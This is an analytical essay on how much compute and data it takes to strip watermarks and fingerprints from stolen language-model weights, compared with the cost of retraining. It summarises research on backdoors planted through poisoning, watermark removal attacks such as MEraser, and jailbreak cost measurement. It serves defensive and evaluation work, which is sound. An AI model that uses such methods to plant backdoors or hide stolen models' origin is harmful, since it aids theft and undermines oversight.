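Research on backdoors, which work in the same way as trigger sets, covers more model sizes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In 0.1% of that text, they linked certain file paths to a harmful command. They then put each model through ordinary post-training on clean data. With 32 attempts per prompt, the smallest model produced the command for 13.1% of the test prompts, the middle one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%.

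These figures combine how well a model learned the rule with how much of it survived, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that planted behaviour lasts longer in larger models. The largest model scored 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, and the later stages changed that by about one percentage point. The gap between sizes may come mostly from how well each model learned the rule.

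Other results conflict. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), up to 91% of one simple backdoor survived a clean-up in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% survived in a model with 1.5 billion. A backdoor planted in a different way lasted better in larger models, though it worked only about half the time. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports success rates of 80% at seven billion parameters and 74% at three billion, but with 100 test prompts each, the difference could easily be chance. In one setting, the success rate of a backdoor in the larger model rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning.

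Some tests can't reveal a trend because nearly all the marks survive. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), for example, reports almost perfect retention in most of its models after fine-tuning on two data sets.

### What the thief knows about the mark

The amount of text needed to plant a backdoor barely depends on model size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a secret phrase, and 100 documents were too few. Overwriting a trigger also means teaching a model a new response to a particular input, so a thief who has discovered the secret inputs may need a similarly small amount of text at any model size. Souly and colleagues didn't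 test this, but their result is a good reason to expect k near zero for such a thief.

A thief who doesn't know the inputs may have to rely on general forgetting, and there the evidence points the other way. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They measured forgetting as the increase in the model's error on its original kind of text. When the fine-tuning data contained none of that text, the results fitted

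increase in error = A × D_ft^β / N^α + E,

where D_ft is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and A, E, α and β are constants for each kind of text. To cause the same forgetting in a larger model, D_ft has to grow as N^(α/β). For 11 of the 12 kinds of text tested, α/β was between about 1.7 and 2.5, and for Wikipedia it was 5.3. If a mark faded at the same rate as general knowledge, k would be around 2, and the removal ratio would rise with model size.

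The largest model in these experiments had 1.27 billion parameters, and the largest set of fine-tuning data had 30 million tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters is 55 times as large, so with k = 2, the same forgetting would take 30 million × 55² ≈ 91 billion tokens. With k = 1.7 or 2.5, it would take roughly 30 billion or 700 billion. These amounts are 0.2 to 5% of 15 trillion tokens, still well below the retraining standard. The estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments and leave out repeated passes over the same tokens.

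But a thief may keep the knowledge while the mark fades. Bethune and colleagues found that mixing 1% of the original kind of text into the fine-tuning data prevented most of the forgetting. A thief can do much the same with public text, which refreshes the model's general knowledge but contains nothing to refresh the secret replies.

An attack that needs a fixed amount of training should also do less damage to a larger model. Fine-tuning erased up to 80% of the progress the smaller models had made in pretraining, while larger models lost less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) found that changing only a few of the weights does not prevent the damage, because forgetting depends mainly on how well the model has learned the new data.

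### What longer training does to a mark

Developers can also train a model of the same size for longer. Wei and colleagues trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times each. For a given number of copies, models trained for longer memorised less. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise the material.

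The two effects may roughly cancel out when developers increase model size and data together, which would help to explain why 250 documents were enough at every size Souly and colleagues tested. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw similar effects in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, using a mark made of invented facts, such as the Argentine origin of a fictional dessert called Heritage Pie. The mark weakened as the training text grew from 100 million to one billion tokens. Larger models learned the mark better than smaller ones when up to 256 documents contained it, but worse when more did.

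When a mark is added also affects whether it survives training. When Wei and colleagues inserted text only during the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the finished one-billion-parameter model no longer retained it. Text inserted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than text spread over the whole run. An owner should therefore keep repeating the mark or add it late. Adding it to the finished model avoids the dilution, but then a longer training run gives the mark no extra protection. The longer run raises D but probably not D_r, so the ratio falls.

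Ordinary training can be slow to remove a mark that a model has learned. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a secret phrase. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, about 1.2% of its full training run. The behavior faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had taught it. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 1.2% would be 180 billion tokens.

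### The type of mark matters more than size

Deliberate removal can be far quicker. In its main tests on three models with seven billion parameters each, the *MEraser* attack used 900 examples to reduce detection of three kinds of trigger mark from 100% to zero. At 1,000 tokens per example and one pass through the data, that is 900,000 tokens, less than one two-millionth of the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2, one of the three models.

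Natural fingerprints in the weights can last much longer. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares Llama 2 with models other developers made from it. Two measures of weight similarity stayed above 0.99 after 1.8 billion tokens of further training, fell to 0.94 and 0.73 after 13 billion, and were near 0.5 after 500 billion, a quarter of the original training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that uses traces of the random starting weights and still identified the right parent model after further training on very different text. But nobody in these comparisons was trying to hide a model's origin, for instance by renumbering the units.

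For trigger marks as weak as those in the *MEraser* tests, removal would still take far less data than training even if D_r rose steeply with model size. If D_r grew with the square of the number of parameters, removing the mark from a 70-billion-parameter model would take 90 million tokens, or 0.0006% of 15 trillion. To meet the retraining standard, D_r would have to grow almost 17-million-fold while the model grew tenfold.

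### What could keep the ratio high?

The ratio would stay high if the thief had to **distil the marked model into a fresh one**, because every cheaper alteration failed. The marked model, with N parameters, processes D_s tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. A new model with N_s parameters then learns from them, at six operations each:

R = 2 × N × D_s + 6 × N_s × D_s.

If the two models are the same size, the ratio of distillation compute to original training compute is 4D_s / 3D, where D_s is the amount of text used to train the new model and D is the amount used to train the original. The ratio is 1.33 if the new model needs as much text as the original did, so distillation takes more compute than retraining. If a quarter of the text is enough, the ratio is 0.33, close to the figure of about a quarter for image classifiers. The ratio needn't fall as models grow, since a more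 capable model probably takes more text to copy. The difficulty for the owner is designing a mark that a thief can't remove with less compute than distillation takes.

**A mark spread through pretraining** could also be expensive to remove. If the thief has to repeat a fraction f of the original training, then

R = 6 × N × f × D,

and the ratio is f at any size. In the extreme case, the strength of a mark would depend only on its share of all the text the model has seen. Halving that share would take as many clean tokens as the whole original run, so f would be 1. The timing experiments suggest that f is lower, because models forget early text when they stop seeing it. Cui and colleagues report that their invented facts survive continued pretraining and fine-tuning, and Wu and Cao (2026), in *SLIM*, report that a different mark in the training data stays detectable after common kinds of post-training.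 Neither result gives a value for f under deliberate removal, which could be far lower.

Removal may also **damage skills that came from expensive post-training**. If post-training took C_post operations and the thief has to repeat a fraction g of it, then

R = 6 × N × D_r + g × C_post,

and the ratio is R / (6 × N × D + C_post). Suppose that post-training took as much compute as pretraining. Repeating a tenth of it would bring the ratio to at least 5%, however small D_r was.

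A thief who kept the original file can instead repair the stripped model by training it on the original's answers. This takes 8 × N × D_fix operations for a model with N parameters and D_fix training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and one billion tokens, it costs about $1,500, so the owner is protected only if the repair fails.

A cheap repair doesn't always fully restore a model. In *MEraser*'s test of one mark on Llama 2, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.8 to 17.3 during the attack and fell only to 7.3 after the repair. For the other two marks, perplexity ended lower than before the attack. These short repairs don't show whether a model would recover skills it had learned through months of reinforcement learning.

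### How far is the largest test from the frontier?

Training the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes about 1,200 times as much. The *Radioactive Feedback* experiments weakened a mark in a model with 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active for each token, but only with inside knowledge of the mark. Published removal tests on models with 70 billion parameters or more are hard to find, so 30 billion may be the largest size with enough published data to estimate how much compute removal takes.

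The price of computing doesn't explain this gap. If each attack used 100 million tokens and cost $110, a research group could try 100 different attacks on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters for about $11,000.

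## How long does the protection last?

The cost of retraining limits what any watermark can protect, and that cost falls every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Someone who wants an unmarked model of a given quality can strip a stolen one or train a new one, and will take the cheaper route. At time t after the model's release, the barrier is therefore

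B(t) = min(R(t), C(t)),

where R is the removal cost and C is what it costs at that time to train an equal model.

### How fast does retraining get cheaper?

A good central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, on which GPT-5 stands 0.56 above GPT-4.5. They then assumed that

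capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to stay at the same level fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

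The estimate depends heavily on k. The three Llama families taken separately give yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

A thief's alternative, training their own model, may get cheaper faster than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match an existing capability. These developers know that the capability is possible, can read about the methods and can train on text that stronger models wrote. For each score on a benchmark index, the analysis tracks how much the smallest training run that reached it shrank between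 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that the results for single score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. They added that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, so a later model that matches a score with less compute may not be as capable. One of these critics, when asked for a forecast, still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold in a year. For a thief who only wants equal benchmark scores, a sixfold yearly drop is probably too low an estimate.

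That rate may be too fast for a thief who has only public methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the historical pace for image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years.

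Neither result applies directly to frontier models. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and they suspect that selecting data carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Model design may matter more at larger scales. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a modern language-model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

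### The jump of 2026

Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, seems to have sped up sharply in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data on 13 models. The prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

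This figure can't be converted into a price. If the error falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute (operations times efficiency), a slope seven times as steep would turn a sixfold yearly gain into 6⁷, or about 280,000-fold. That isn't a believable fall in the cost of training. The error also depends on how much compute OpenAI used for each run. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in which case the jump won't repeat.

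Pretraining error is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Kaplan makes the general point that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Benchmark indexes don't show the 2026 break at all. METR's researchers hypothesize that the gap between perplexity and capability measures arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

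The new data are a reason to expect retraining to get cheaper somewhat faster than sixfold a year, without saying how much faster.

### When does retraining become the cheaper route?

Let r be the removal ratio at release, so that R = r × C(0), and suppose that R stays the same while the cost of retraining falls by a factor g each year. The two are equal when C(0) / gᵗ = r × C(0), which gives

t = ln(1/r) / ln(g) years.

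If r = 10% and g = 6, t is 2.303 / 1.792 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If r = 1%, t doubles to about 31 months. Other rates give the following results.

| Yearly fall in retraining cost | Months until retraining is cheaper, if removal costs 10% of the original training | If removal costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | 80 |
| 3-fold | 25 | 50 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 31 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 24 |
| 20-fold | 9 | 18 |
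| 60-fold | 7 | 13 |

Large errors in g change the date less than one might expect. Raising g tenfold, from 6 to 60, only roughly halves the wait, because the wait depends on the logarithm of g.

Cheaper chips don't change the date when retraining becomes as cheap as removing the mark, because they lower both costs by the same factor. Hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, according to an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The dollar cost of retraining therefore falls by a factor of 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 a year and the cost of removal by a factor of 1.3, so the ratio between them still falls by a factor of 6. For a final run of $260 million, the two costs still become equal after about 15 months, but at $19 million instead of $26 million.

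Labour costs affect when retraining becomes cheaper than removing the mark. If training a model takes a team that costs $10 million in any year, retraining will always cost more than a $2.6 million removal, however cheap computing becomes.

The removal cost, R, can also fall, but for different reasons. Someone who retrains in 2029 can use a smaller network that performs as well as the 2026 model and needs less compute per token. A thief who removes the watermark from the 2026 model has to work with the original network, so R falls only if someone finds a way to do it with fewer tokens or less labour.

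If such improvements cut the removal cost by a factor h each year, retraining gains on it only by g/h, so the formula becomes

t = ln(1/r) / ln(g/h).

With g = 6 and h = 2, the 3-fold row of the table applies, and removal and retraining cost the same after 25 months for a 10% mark and 50 months for a 1% mark. With h = 3, the two costs become equal after 40 and 80 months. If removal gets cheaper as fast as retraining does, they never become equal.

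Removal costs are more likely to drop suddenly, when someone publishes a new method, than to decline smoothly. Suppose removing a mark costs 10% as much as the original training, and six months after release a new attack lowers that to 0.1%. Removal stays cheaper than retraining until month 46 instead of month 15.

Many of the marks tested so far are so weak that the fall in training costs hardly matters. A thief who can strip the mark from a 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens uses seven millionths of the original compute. If training costs fall sixfold each year, retraining would take more than six and a half years to fall to that fraction of its original cost. The falling cost of retraining limits protection only for an owner whose mark is already very hard to remove.

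### The prize shrinks as well

The gain from theft can't exceed the thief's replacement cost plus the cost of delay, so cheaper retraining also makes the stolen file less valuable. Take a thief who would otherwise retrain, is in no hurry, and counts only computing. The final run costs $260 million at release and stripping the mark costs a constant $26 million. Stealing and stripping then brings in:

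- $234 million at release,
- about $80 million after six months,
- about $17 million after a year,
- nothing after 15 months.

A watermark makes stripping unprofitable only once retraining costs less than removing the mark. If removal costs 10% as much as retraining at release, the mark fails while the model is new and most worth stealing, and starts to work only when there is little left to protect. Faster progress shortens this unprotected period. An owner who wants to cover the first months needs a ratio of removal cost to retraining cost close to 1 at release. A later rise in the ratio is no substitute, because it only reflects cheaper retraining and the mark is no harder to remove.

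The savings from removing a watermark instead of retraining don't shrink this way when the training data is hard to get, so a medical model trained on several hospitals' records can stay expensive to replace for many years.

A later fall in the cost of retraining doesn't undo a theft. If a company sold access to stolen weights in 2026, its profits and avoided costs date from 2026, even if anyone could train such a model for a few million dollars in 2028. An unrelated model is also just as unlikely to match on 100 secret questions in 2028 as it was in 2026. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives an owner three years to sue from when they discovered the theft or should have discovered it, so the owner may still need the evidence after the model's commercial life ends.

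### What a few weeks of protection are worth: Denuvo

Computer game publishers have long paid for protection that they expect hackers to break. One such system, Denuvo, stops people from running unauthorised copies of a PC game. Hackers try to produce a crack, a modified version that runs without permission, and once a hacker releases one, anyone can download it.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue a game loses when hackers crack its protection. He studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on the PC game store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Many stayed protected for at least 12 weeks, by which time most games sell very little, while hackers cracked many others sooner, according to Ars Technica's *The true cost of game piracy* (2024). Volckmann compared the two groups, using the numbers of user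 reviews and players as substitutes for sales because Steam doesn't publish sales figures.

A crack lowered revenue by about 19% in each week in which it was available. The total loss therefore depends on how much of its revenue the game has yet to earn:

| When the crack appears | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| First week | 20% |
| After six weeks | 5% |
| After twelve weeks | close to zero |

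The first two rows come from the summary in Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* and the third from Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. The figures are consistent. If a crack costs 19% of the remaining revenue, and a crack after six weeks costs 5% of the total, then about 5/19, or a quarter, of the revenue remained at six weeks, and the typical game had already earned the other three quarters. Volckmann concludes that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since many players dislike it.

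The comparison would be misleading if hackers cracked the most popular games first, because those games would have unusual sales anyway. heise online's *Games* reports that neither price nor user ratings explained which games hackers cracked sooner. This supports the comparison but doesn't rule out other differences, such as how eagerly players awaited a game. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect measures of sales, particularly if buyers of cracked games behave differently from other buyers. And because every game in the sample had Denuvo, the study can't show how many customers a publisher loses by using it.

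More recently, InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) describes a burst of Denuvo cracks in early September, six of them within a day, mostly by a hacker called voices38. Several of the games were old, and *Mortal Kombat 1* had come out in 2023, so its protection had lasted far longer than it needed to. Newer games were cracked sooner after release. The same hacker took a month to crack Capcom's *Pragmata*, and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was cracked almost as soon as it reached Steam. If Volckmann's estimates still apply, *Pragmata* may have lost between 5 and 20% of its revenue, and *LEGO Batman* about 20%.

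Some hackers now bypass Denuvo's copy protection instead of removing it. They run the game under a hypervisor, a program that sits beneath the operating system and can feed the protection false information. The protection stays in the file but no longer works, as when someone evades a watermark. Players have to switch off some of Windows' security features to use this method, which limits its appeal.

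Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, then sued voices38 in September, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Ten days after VGC's report, DenuvOwO, a group known for hypervisor bypasses, announced that it was giving up. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, links the decision to Irdeto's attempt to have a court identify voices38, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited legal action as a concern. When a few skilled people supply the methods that everyone else uses, frightening one of them can restore some of the protection that the technology has lost. It is too early to tell whether the effect will last.

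### How long is a frontier model worth stealing?

AI models stay valuable for longer than most games, but not by much. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Just over two months later, Pachocki's data included its successor, GPT-6.2, and a stronger internal model. OpenAI released a new model roughly every three months between GPT-5.2 in late 2025 and GPT-6.2 about a year later, with at least GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 in between.

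Rivals also catch up quickly. Ho and colleagues compared the ten best models in 2025 and found them within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the tenth-best model was a little over four months behind the best. Open-weight models follow a few months later.

This pace may have increased. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, though METR is unsure what caused the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old speed, a lead that used to last six months would last about three. In the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's came later for the same reason. On that view, each developer speeds up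 once rather than continuing to accelerate.

Developers don't publish revenue by model, so how fast earnings fade is a matter of judgement. If a model's monthly earnings halve every four months as customers move to newer models, it earns 65% of its lifetime total in the first six months, 88% in the first year and 93% in the first 15 months. If earnings halve only every eight months, because some businesses have built products around the model and don't want to test a new one, it earns 73% in the first 15 months.

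Under either assumption, a mark that costs 10% of the original training to remove leaves the model exposed for most of its profitable life. The exposure comes from the low cost of removal rather than the falling cost of training, since retraining is still more expensive than removal during that time. A mark that cost as much to remove as the original training would need to hold for perhaps a year, after which a thief would have little reason to attack it just to get the model.

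### Why a watermark has to last longer than a game's protection

Until someone cracks a game's Denuvo protection, nobody can play an unauthorised copy, and each week of delay brings in sales that the publisher would otherwise have lost. A watermark only provides evidence, so a thief can sell access to the stolen model from the first day.

A game publisher loses almost nothing to a crack that appears in month 14, because the sales are already in, but a model owner can still lose a court case because of a removal method that appears that late. Suppose a company uses stolen weights for a year and earns most of what they can bring in. In month 14 it strips the mark from its only copy, and in month 18 the owner persuades a court to order an inspection. By then, the company has already profited from the theft, and its copy no longer carries the mark that could prove it.

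By then, the company could also replace the file completely by training an equal model and presenting it as the one it had been using all along. If the compute needed to train an equal model falls sixfold each year, training one in month 18 takes about 7% of the original compute.

An owner can prepare for both tricks by collecting evidence while the model is in use. If the owner sends the secret questions to the suspect's service in month 3 and has an independent party record the answers, later removal can't erase that record. The replacement model won't reproduce the recorded answers, so the company will have to explain why a model it claims is unchanged now answers differently. This works only if outsiders can query the service and the host hasn't screened out the questions. If a thief uses the model privately, the mark has to survive in the file until an inspector reads it, which could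 be years after the model has stopped being worth stealing.

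## How should the cost of removal be reported?

Developers often describe a watermark as robust to fine-tuning, but this description leaves out how much training the mark survived and whether the training was meant to remove it. Xu and colleagues define robustness as surviving changes such as fine-tuning, deleting weights and merging models, but set no budget for the attacker. Nasery and colleagues observe that most tests of language-model fingerprints cover only changes that honest users make. LeaFBench, a fingerprint benchmark, has the same limitation. The 149 target models that *SetPrint* (2026) takes from it include fine-tuned and compressed copies, but ordinary fine-tuning and compression are not attempts to hide a model's origin.

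The number of training steps doesn't help much either. A thousand steps use 4 million tokens if each step trains on eight 500-token examples, but about 2 billion if each step trains on 512 examples of 4,000 tokens.

Developers' own tests also tend to be too lenient. Researchers who try to make a model's safety training survive hostile fine-tuning often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other people tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026).

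### A reporting form

Readers need the cost of the cheapest successful removal and the cost of training an equal model, in the same unit, to compare a mark with the retraining standard. They also need to know what the attacker started with and what the attack did to the model. The form below builds on the four budget dimensions (lost usefulness, training cost, data and knowledge of the mark) in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*.

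| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Compute | FLOP used by the attack, and the same amount as a share of training |
| Data | Amount, type and source, including any public model the attacker started from |
| Capability loss | Change in score on several benchmarks |
| Detection | Results before and after the attack, at a stated false-positive rate |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knew about the scheme, its secrets and the model |
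| Search | Cost of failed attempts and of tuning the attack |
| Reuse | Cost of applying the finished method to a second model |
| Money | Dollar cost of computing and labour, with the date of the prices |

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for measuring compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) when testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. Running times can differ by orders of magnitude between processors, but the number of operations stays the same, and anyone can convert it into energy or dollars.

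Removal needs to be reported as a share of training because other comparisons can mislead. In *ArmSSL* (2026), a scheme for marking image models, a pruning attack took about 12 to 18% of the training time. The attack seems slow when compared with embedding the mark, because it took two to three times as long, but embedding took only 4 to 8% of the training time.

**Data.** Most thieves can't carry out an attack that needs a hospital's private scans, even if it uses little compute. Lukas and colleagues recommend listing the amount of data and the number of correct labels. The form also has a field for any public model the attacker starts from, because such a model provides the benefit of data and compute that somebody else paid for.

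**Capability loss.** A model can be seriously damaged even if its average score barely changes. If a classifier with a thousand classes stops recognizing one of them, its accuracy can fall by only about 0.1 points, so Lukas and colleagues recommend checking each class. In language models, different skills often decline together, but not always. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering cut a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at least 10%, its scores on four other benchmarks also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases.

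The benchmarks must also be large enough to detect small losses. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that answers about half of them correctly, the margin of error is roughly four points either way, so a loss of two points could easily go unnoticed.

Some studies report detection as a single score averaged over all possible thresholds. In *SELF* (2025), two fingerprints had almost the same average, 0.987 and 0.986, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detected 88.8% of related models and the second 97.9%. Even a 1% rate is too high for an owner who screens thousands of models.

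A report should give the detection rate before the attack as well as after it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested attacks on text watermarks. In one test, paraphrasing hid the mark in every text that the detector had flagged, but the detector had flagged only 57% of the marked texts before the attack. Li and colleagues also point out that their 1% false-positive rate is a target used to set the detector, and that they didn't measure the rate separately. A report should likewise make clear whether its false-positive rate is a target or a measured rate.

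A removal cost measured with inside knowledge, such as the secret list of preferences in *Radioactive Feedback*, may be far lower than an outsider's cost. Li and colleagues therefore rank attacks that first steal information about the mark separately from attacks that only rewrite the text.

Researchers often count only the run that worked and leave out the search that led to it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a paper on making image classifiers resist hostile inputs, states that its FLOP estimates exclude "preliminary failed runs". In watermark removal, those runs could use most of the compute. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), fine-tuning removed the mark, but keeping the model useful required carefully chosen data and an extensive search for good training settings.

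Hossain and colleagues require 40 trials for each combination of attack and model. If one trial takes 2% of the training compute, 40 trials take 80%. A thief might find good settings sooner or look for them on a smaller model. But without the secret inputs, the thief can't check after each trial whether the mark is gone.

Finding an attack and retraining a model both involve failed runs, so a removal ratio should count them for both or for neither. Comparing the whole search for an attack with only the final training run would make the mark look stronger than it is.

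*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing jailbreaks, records queries, running time and FLOP, and counts the resources needed to find an attack separately from those needed to use it. This separation can change which attack appears to need the fewest resources. One attack in the *MarkSec* tests, MIP, edited 100 texts in five to nine seconds. That excludes the earlier stage of working out which words the watermark favours, for which the researchers allowed up to 30 minutes of computing. Someone attacking the watermark for the first time has to run both stages, but someone who already has the word list needs only the few seconds. Li and colleagues list the excluded stages beside each running time, which is a good model for watermark studies.

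A cost in dollars can include people's work, which FLOP leave out. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and direct expenses for each phase of a cyberattack, and gave ranges instead of single figures. Watermark researchers could do the same for adapting a removal method, tuning it and repairing the model. A dollar figure also needs a date, because computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, an attack that cost $10 in 2021 costs less than $3 in 2026.

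### A curve instead of a single point

A thief with a larger budget can usually remove a mark with less damage, so one pair of numbers describes only one of the thief's options. A better report would give the whole curve:

L(B) = the smallest capability loss among all known attacks that cost at most B and bring detection below the owner's threshold.

The curve never rises, because a thief can always leave part of the budget unspent. It reaches zero at or before the retraining cost, since that budget is enough to train an equal model without the mark. For an ideal mark, the loss would stay high until that point and then drop to zero.

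Ehghaghi and colleagues draw similar curves for jailbreaks, plotting the attack's success rate against cumulative FLOP. In their example, one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts rates both equally unsafe, although the second model takes ten times as much work to jailbreak.

Suppose researchers have found four attacks on a model that costs $260 million to retrain. The last two columns add each attack's cost to the value of the lost capability, for a thief who loses $5 million per benchmark point and for one who loses $20 million.

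| Budget, as a share of retraining | Smallest loss, in points | Total cost at $5 million a point | Total cost at $20 million a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 | $31 million | $121 million |
| 3% | 4 | $28 million | $88 million |
| 10% | 1.5 | $34 million | $56 million |
| 25% | 0.5 | $68 million | $75 million |
| 100% (retraining) | 0 | $260 million | $260 million |

The thief who cares less about quality does best with the 3% attack, and the thief who cares more does best with the 10% attack. Each thief's total is the R + L in the deterrence inequality, so an owner can use the curve to find what removal would cost each kind of thief.

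A fixed limit on capability loss hides this choice. With the same attacks and measurements, the removal ratio in this example is 0.03 if the limit is five points, 0.10 if it is two, and 0.25 if it is one. If no loss is allowed, only retraining is left, so the ratio is 1 and the mark meets the retraining standard.

The choice of limit can change published results in the same way. Lukas and colleagues allowed attacks to lower accuracy by up to five points, and all eleven marks failed on ImageNet. With a limit of two and a half points, the mark of Jia and colleagues would have passed, because the best attack on it lowered accuracy by three points. The other ten would still have failed.

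Requiring a minimum text quality can also change which attack looks strongest. In a *MarkSec* test on texts from a Mistral model, an attack called SIRA hid the mark in 89% of the texts the detector had flagged, and simple rewriting by a language model hid it in 82%. When Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if an automatic grader also found the text good enough, rewriting succeeded on 78% of all texts and SIRA on 44%.

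### What does a failed attack prove?

If somebody removes a mark for $1,000, the removal cost is at most $1,000. A failed $1,000 attempt shows only that this tester couldn't remove the mark with that method and budget. The removal cost could still be $10, because a more skilled attacker might know a better method.

Before any testing, an owner knows that R lies between zero and the retraining cost. Each cheaper successful attack lowers the upper limit. Failed attacks don't raise the lower limit, although many failures by skilled people who know the scheme suggest that R is not close to zero.

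A model can seem much safer than it is if testers try only attacks that fail, as jailbreak tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues show. They tried three attacks on a version of Tulu 3, an open-weight language model, and measured the compute each needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests. Two of the attacks, including the one that used by far the most compute per step, did not reach that rate in ten steps. The third, which wraps the request in ready-made templates, reached it with about 52 trillion operations per request, a tiny amount.

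Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost of the two failed attacks as infinite. For a watermark, "more than" followed by the amount spent would be better, because "infinite" suggests that the mark can't be removed, and ten steps aren't enough to show that.

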